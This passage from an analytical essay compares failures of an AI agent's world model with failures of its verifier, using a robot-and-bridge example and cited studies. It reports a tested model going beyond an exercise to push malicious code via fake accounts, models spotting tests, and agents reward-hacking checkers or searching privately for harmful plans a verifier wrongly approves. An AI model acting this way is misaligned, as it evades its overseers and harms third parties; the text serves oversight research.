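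In a number of runs, a mistake in the testers' instructions also led the model to believe that no solution existed within the exercise. That may have pushed it towards forbidden solutions, but in other runs the model had what it needed within the exercise and still went outside it. So the incident involved the testers' wrong picture of the agent, at least one false belief they had given it, and the agent's readiness to do harm. Correcting only the agent's belief about the maintainer would have left most of these problems in place.

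### When each party has to model the other

The verifier's model, as defined at the start, covers the agent's environment but not the agent. That is enough when the verifier can read the agent's policy, as in a proof about a fixed program. AISI's testers had to predict a policy that nobody could read, and no amount of information about the network would have corrected their prediction. A diagnosis should list this kind of error separately, because fixing it requires studying the agent.

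The verifier is also part of the agent's environment. One of Mythos 5's arguments was that responsible organisers would never direct it at strangers, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. The argument also relied on the testers being careful, but they were relying on the model's training.

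Such reliance can lead a robot and its verifier to take a risk that each would refuse alone. Suppose half of all bridges have a fall rate of 0.001 per crossing, half have 0.02, and nobody can tell them apart. The average is 0.0105, so a robot that loses 100 in a fall would take the road. The verifier would calculate a 48% chance of a fall in 100 crossings and refuse. Now suppose each believes that the other can recognise a dangerous bridge and lets one through only once in 1,000 times. The robot asks for the bridge, expecting a refusal if it is dangerous. The verifier takes the request as evidence of safety, lowers its estimate from 48% to 9.6%, and approves. The robot takes the approval as evidence too, puts the chance of a fall at about 0.001, and crosses.

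After the accident, a differential monitor would find almost no difference between the two models of the bridge. Each model followed correctly from a false belief about the other party. The intervention works well here. If the owner tells the robot that the verifier can't recognise a dangerous bridge, the robot goes back to the road.

Scoring can fail completely if one party reacts to the other's forecasts. Henzinger and colleagues' guarantee requires the environment's true probabilities to be fixed before the model makes its prediction. That condition no longer holds if the verifier forecasts that an agent will behave well, and the agent reads the forecast and becomes less careful.

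The correction test has a similar weakness when the agent can tell that it is a test. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. But the newer Claude models also recognised much more often that the scenario was a test of their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or are better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about the reason. Similarly, if an owner stands beside the bridge with a clipboard and tells the robot that the planks are dangerous, the robot may take the road because it believes the planks are dangerous or because it has noticed the test.

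## Which failure is more dangerous

The verifier's model was wrong in every bridge case that ended with falls, and in one of those cases the agent's model was right. The verifier's error therefore seems worse when the verifier inspects every request and can block it, as those cases assumed.

There is also a general argument that the verifier's error becomes the more dangerous of the two as AI advances, though each of its four premises faces a serious objection. First, capable agents tend to correct their own models. Second, a false certificate gives no warning until it fails. Third, a capable agent that searches for good plans will tend to find the ones that the verifier wrongly approves. Fourth, a sound verifier can stop a mistaken agent, so it matters most that the verifier is right.

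### Whether capability corrects the agent's model

An agent with a wrong model loses reward, so its developers have a reason to correct it, and every action produces data they can use. Training a better agent does not improve the verifier's model. Suppose the robot learns from its own crossings while the verifier relies on a survey from the year the bridge opened. After 10,000 crossings with about 200 falls, the robot's estimate of the chance of a fall is about 0.02, accurate to within about 0.003, while the verifier still uses 0.001.

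However, agents are better at some steps than others, and some of their errors produce evidence that seems to confirm them. Lu and colleagues point out that a long task often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. An agent's weakness at that step may go unnoticed until a long plan relies on it.

Self-confirming errors are less worrying because they are mostly pessimistic and usually lead only to a detour. Dangers that the agent underestimates are worse if they are rare, because the agent may then take the risk for years before it discovers its mistake.

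Suppose each crossing has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing the bridge, but the robot's model puts the chance at zero. At 1,000 crossings a year, the robot has a 90% chance of working for ten years without any evidence of its mistake. Improving an agent's capability therefore corrects its frequent errors much more reliably than its rare, catastrophic ones. The verifier has no better record of collapses, though it may contain some engineering knowledge that the robot lacks.

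### How long a false certificate stays hidden

A verifier's wrong approval looks the same as a correct one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) calls a checker's acceptance of a wrong answer a "silent false positive." If the agent behaves well, as the robot does when it takes the road, the verifier's error can go unnoticed until a different agent asks to cross the bridge.

One objection is that monitors can test the verifier's model while the agent works. Another is that the verifier's task is easier than the agent's, because the verifier's model only has to err on the side of caution, while the agent needs a fairly accurate model to do its job.

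A checker can be stricter without rejecting more correct answers. Ray gave two open-source maths checkers the same 100 answers, of which 40 were right. Both accepted all 40, but the looser checker also accepted 10 wrong answers, while the stricter one accepted none. Ray warns that a strict checker may reject valid answers in an unexpected format. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems that can pass a difficult case from a checker that uses few resources to a reliable one that uses more. These systems may need to use the reliable checker more often to keep both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections rare.

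Neither objection removes the problem. The betting monitor on the bridge usually needed two falls before it raised an alarm, and a cautious model covers only the dangers someone included in it. For example, a verifier may allow a generous margin for wet planks but none for rusty rivets. Still, a certificate with a wide margin and a working monitor is much less likely to fail without warning than one that rests on a single best estimate.

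### Searching for plans that pass

Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If an agent has 1,000 different harmful plans and the verifier's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 63%. With 5,000 plans, it is over 99%. An agent that can predict the verdicts can search in private and submit only a plan that will pass, so the verifier never sees the plans it would have rejected.

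The same selection happens without any bad intent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that makes $N$ attempts at a task and submits one of those that a verifier accepts, chosen at random. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right, $\tau$ the chance that the verifier accepts a right attempt, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance of submitting a right answer is

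$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad a = \tau p, \qquad s = a + f(1-p).$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt, and $a/s$ is the share of accepted attempts that are right. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they can't raise the success rate above $a/s$.

Suppose only 1% of attempts at a hard task are right, and the verifier accepts every right attempt and 2% of the wrong ones.

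| Attempts | Right answer with a perfect verifier | Right answer with this verifier | Wrong answer with this verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% | 66% |

With ten attempts, the flawed verifier produces nearly as many right answers as a perfect one, so a small trial that counts only successes will make it look excellent. With 1,000 attempts, two in three answers from the same verifier are wrong.

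Iyengar reports a similar ceiling on a set of maths problems. With enough attempts, a small Llama model found the right answer at least once on 98% of the problems, but selecting its most common answer solved only about 43%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) adds that an answer the verifier accepts only after many failures is more likely to be a false positive, because the failures suggest that the task is too hard for the model.

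When judges give scores instead of verdicts, search has a similar effect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider a system that picks the candidate with the highest average score from a panel. Apart from any fixed bias, the average amount by which the panel overrates the winner is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates and $v$ measures how widely the panel's average error varies. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 doubles this limit. It is the planner's problem of overrated plans again, with the verifier's errors in place of the agent's.

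Ray's experiments show how quickly a search can find a bad checker's faults. In one, a program kept and varied whatever earned the most reward from a faulty maths checker. It ended with an average reward of 0.967, but a strict checker accepted only 15% of its answers. When the strict checker gave the reward instead, the program earned 0.762, and every rewarded answer was right by that checker's standard. Even a search with no training found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. Ray planted the faults and supplied a fixed set of answer templates, so these figures don't show how common such faults are in real checkers.

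Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit their verifiers more often. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that, among tasks AI agents appeared to pass, the share involving cheating generally rose from one model release to the next. On 49 programming tasks, that share rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5. The trend reversed with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never reached zero.

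*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. When stuck on science and maths problems, weaker models took shortcuts more often than stronger ones, but the stronger models' shortcuts more often led to answers that counted as correct. More capable agents seem more likely to succeed when they try an exploit, while how often they try seems to depend more on their training and aims.

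One objection is that an agent with the overseer's aims would warn the overseer instead. For example, a robot that correctly estimates the chance of a fall at 0.02 could report that figure to a verifier that uses 0.001. Its ability to find the verifier's errors would then be an advantage, because the owner could correct each error it found.

The owner can use warnings even from an agent that may be dishonest. If the robot says that the bridge is more dangerous than the verifier estimates, the owner risks only an unnecessary detour by believing it. If it says that the bridge is safer, the owner should ask for evidence. But an agent whose aims differ from the owner's will leave out warnings that would interfere with its aims, and an agent trained on the verifier's approval loses reward whenever its warning leads the verifier to reject a plan. The objection therefore holds for agents whose aims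 are known to be good, and those agents have the least need for a verifier.

### Whether the verifier can block in time

A verifier with the right model kept every robot off the dangerous bridge, whatever the robot's own world model or goal. To do that, a verifier has to check every consequential action before the agent takes it. Suppose a mistaken agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a verifier with a perfect model inspects 95% of them at random. The chance that at least one harmful action escapes inspection is 40%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the verifier would have to inspect 99.9% of the actions.

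Speed also affects how dangerous a failure is. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) warn in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief, that opponents in military and security settings could deceive or disrupt AI systems so quickly that human oversight comes too late.

One reply is that the verifier can restrict an agent's powers in advance instead of inspecting each action. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, suggest that a laboratory system that can run only approved procedures and is constrained by physical interlocks may be more trustworthy than an office agent whose work seems less serious but who has passwords and unrestricted network access.

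Such limits work however fast the agent acts, but whoever sets them has to predict which permissions are harmless. The UK AI Security Institute's testers got this wrong when they allowed internet access. Restricting an agent in advance makes the verifier's job easier, but the verifier can still be wrong about what the agent can do with its remaining permissions.

### The case that the agent's error is worse

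The comparison of the two errors so far assumes that every agent has a competent verifier. Most deployed agents probably lack a verifier with an adequate model of the agent's surroundings. Zhu and Cai reviewed work on agents up to the end of August 2026. They found better evidence that agents can act in new ways than that agents can recover from errors or that their work can be independently verified. The review doesn't count deployed agents, so "most" is a judgment. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model for safety-critical use.

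Without an effective verifier, the agent's own model and goal determine what happens. A robot with a good goal but a wrong model crosses the bridge, and nothing stops it.

Good intentions give little protection against a confident mistake. Suppose an agent that has to free disk space deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, believing it is a spare. The agent wanted what the hospital wanted, but it had no reason to ask first because its model predicted no harm. The loss is strong evidence that the model was wrong, but it comes too late to save the records.

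Greater capability can make such mistakes worse, because people give a capable agent more authority and may run thousands of copies of it. If 1,000 robots share a world model that omits the weather, all of them may be on bridges when it starts to rain, too late to benefit from anything learned from the first fall.

Xu and colleagues go further and argue that safety is a property of the agent's prior beliefs. Their pessimistic agent stays honest without a verifier because its wrong model can't represent a low risk of detection. They therefore want to define an AI system as safe only if there is no unsafe action that it could keep taking in the long run.

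They also criticise Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to prove safety relative to a world model. A policy may pass the verifier when it is checked against the agent's own flawed world model and still be catastrophic. A proof about a fixed policy also doesn't show what policy an agent will end up with if it keeps learning.

The first criticism assumes that the verifier shares the agent's flawed model, which the proposal doesn't require. A verifier with an independent model may catch the error. The second criticism is stronger, because an agent that changes after its certificate is issued may no longer match the proof's description. Expiring certificates would help only if the agent changes slowly enough.

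Under Xu and colleagues' definition, a verifier also needs a world model. Working out which actions an agent could keep taking usually requires knowing what data those actions would produce, which depends on the true environment. The pessimistic agent is an exception because its honesty doesn't depend on the true risk, but its designer still has to know what a successful deception would be worth.

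### When both models come from the same source

A verifier helps a well-meaning agent only when it is right about something that the agent has wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If they are wrong at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong at the rate

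$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

When both error rates are 10%, the probability that the agent and verifier are both wrong is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, the correlation is 0, so both are wrong 1% of the time and the verifier catches 90% of the agent's errors. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong 3.7% of the time and the verifier catches 63%. If the two models share a simulator or training data and therefore all their errors, the correlation is 1, so both are wrong 10% of the time and the verifier catches none of the agent's errors.

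Zhang and colleagues describe how a shared error can arise when the same world model is used for both training and testing. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a vehicle trained in it may learn to drive too fast, but will still score well if its developers test it in the same model. Every system trained in the model, and every certificate or decision based on it, inherits the flaw "silently, at scale". A public agency buying a self-driving shuttle may have little choice but to rely on the seller's simulator, because it is often the most useful one.

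Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* concludes that whoever deploys a system must establish that the simulated environment is valid for the intended use before relying on it. Waiting for a failure isn't enough, since the error may spread unnoticed. Both documents argue from examples and do not measure how often this happens.

Researchers have measured a related problem, how often AI models make the same mistakes when they answer questions or judge answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines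 AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for differences in accuracy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A panel of $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$ carries about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Here the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. "Wrong" here meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some of these items may simply have been ambiguous.

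Newer judges are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

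Choosing a different kind of judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and judges of a different design. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one comparison, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the models' internal states were read in another way, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

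A larger panel may even make things worse. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges, and a majority vote will accept nearly all of those.

Agreement among the judges can't reveal such an error. Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone aren't enough to distinguish an error shared by all the judges from a real difference in quality, so the owner needs some outside measurement. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial solution for yes-or-no judgments. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

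These studies are about answers to questions, and most didn't compare an acting agent's world model with its verifier's. Some of the shared errors may come from misread instructions or disputed answers. Still, the studies make it hard to assume that AI systems from different companies will make independent errors.

Greater independence also doesn't justify every loss of accuracy. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time. With an independent verifier that is wrong 30% of the time, both are wrong in 3% of cases. With a verifier that is wrong 10% of the time but whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the agent's, both are wrong in 3.7% of cases. The less accurate verifier is therefore slightly better if the agent's errors are unintentional, but much worse if the agent pursues harmful goals, because such an agent benefits from all of the verifier's errors, shared or not.

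### What changes the ranking

Which failure is more dangerous depends on the agent's aims and on how much the verifier inspects, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the agent's and the verifier's world models are each wrong 10% of the time, with independent errors. A well-meaning agent requests a harmful action only when its model is wrong, while an agent with harmful aims always requests one. The verifier approves a harmful action it inspects only when its own model is wrong, and uninspected actions go ahead.

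| Situation | Chance of harm | If the agent's error rate is halved | If the verifier's error rate is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning agent, every action inspected | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Well-meaning agent, half of actions inspected | 5.5% | 2.75% | 5.25% |
| Harmful aims, every action inspected | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Harmful aims, every action inspected, ten plans to try | 65% | 65% | 40% |

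The two errors are equally dangerous if the agent is well-meaning and the verifier inspects every action. If the verifier inspects only half of the actions, improving the agent's model helps far more than improving the verifier's. If the agent has harmful aims, improving its model doesn't help and may make it better at doing harm. The last row assumes that the verifier's errors on the ten plans are independent. The verifier's error rate would matter even more in a search through more plans.

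If the two models in the first row had identical errors, the chance of harm would be 10% instead of 1%. Building one of them from a separate source could then prevent nine out of ten harmful actions without making either model more accurate. A separate source would make no difference in the third row, where the agent's requests don't depend on its model.

A verifier that has no power to block an agent can still do damage when it is wrong, because people may give an agent more authority if it has a certificate. If a body that only gives advice wrongly certifies the robot, people could end up using it on a hundred bridges instead of one.

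The time available to correct either model depends on whether the damage from a failure can be reversed. If only a parcel is lost in a fall, both errors do fairly little harm, provided someone reports the falls to the verifier. If the first fall is a disaster, correction comes too late, and safety depends on what the models already contained.

In that case, a well-meaning agent is safe if either its own model or the verifier's is cautious enough, because the agent will avoid the action or the verifier will refuse it. If the agent has harmful aims, only the verifier's caution can prevent the action, and if nobody inspects the agent, only the agent's own caution can. An owner who can't inspect everything should therefore inspect irreversible actions first. That requires a model that can tell which actions are irreversible, and the agent that deleted the hospital's records would have classed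 the deletion as reversible.
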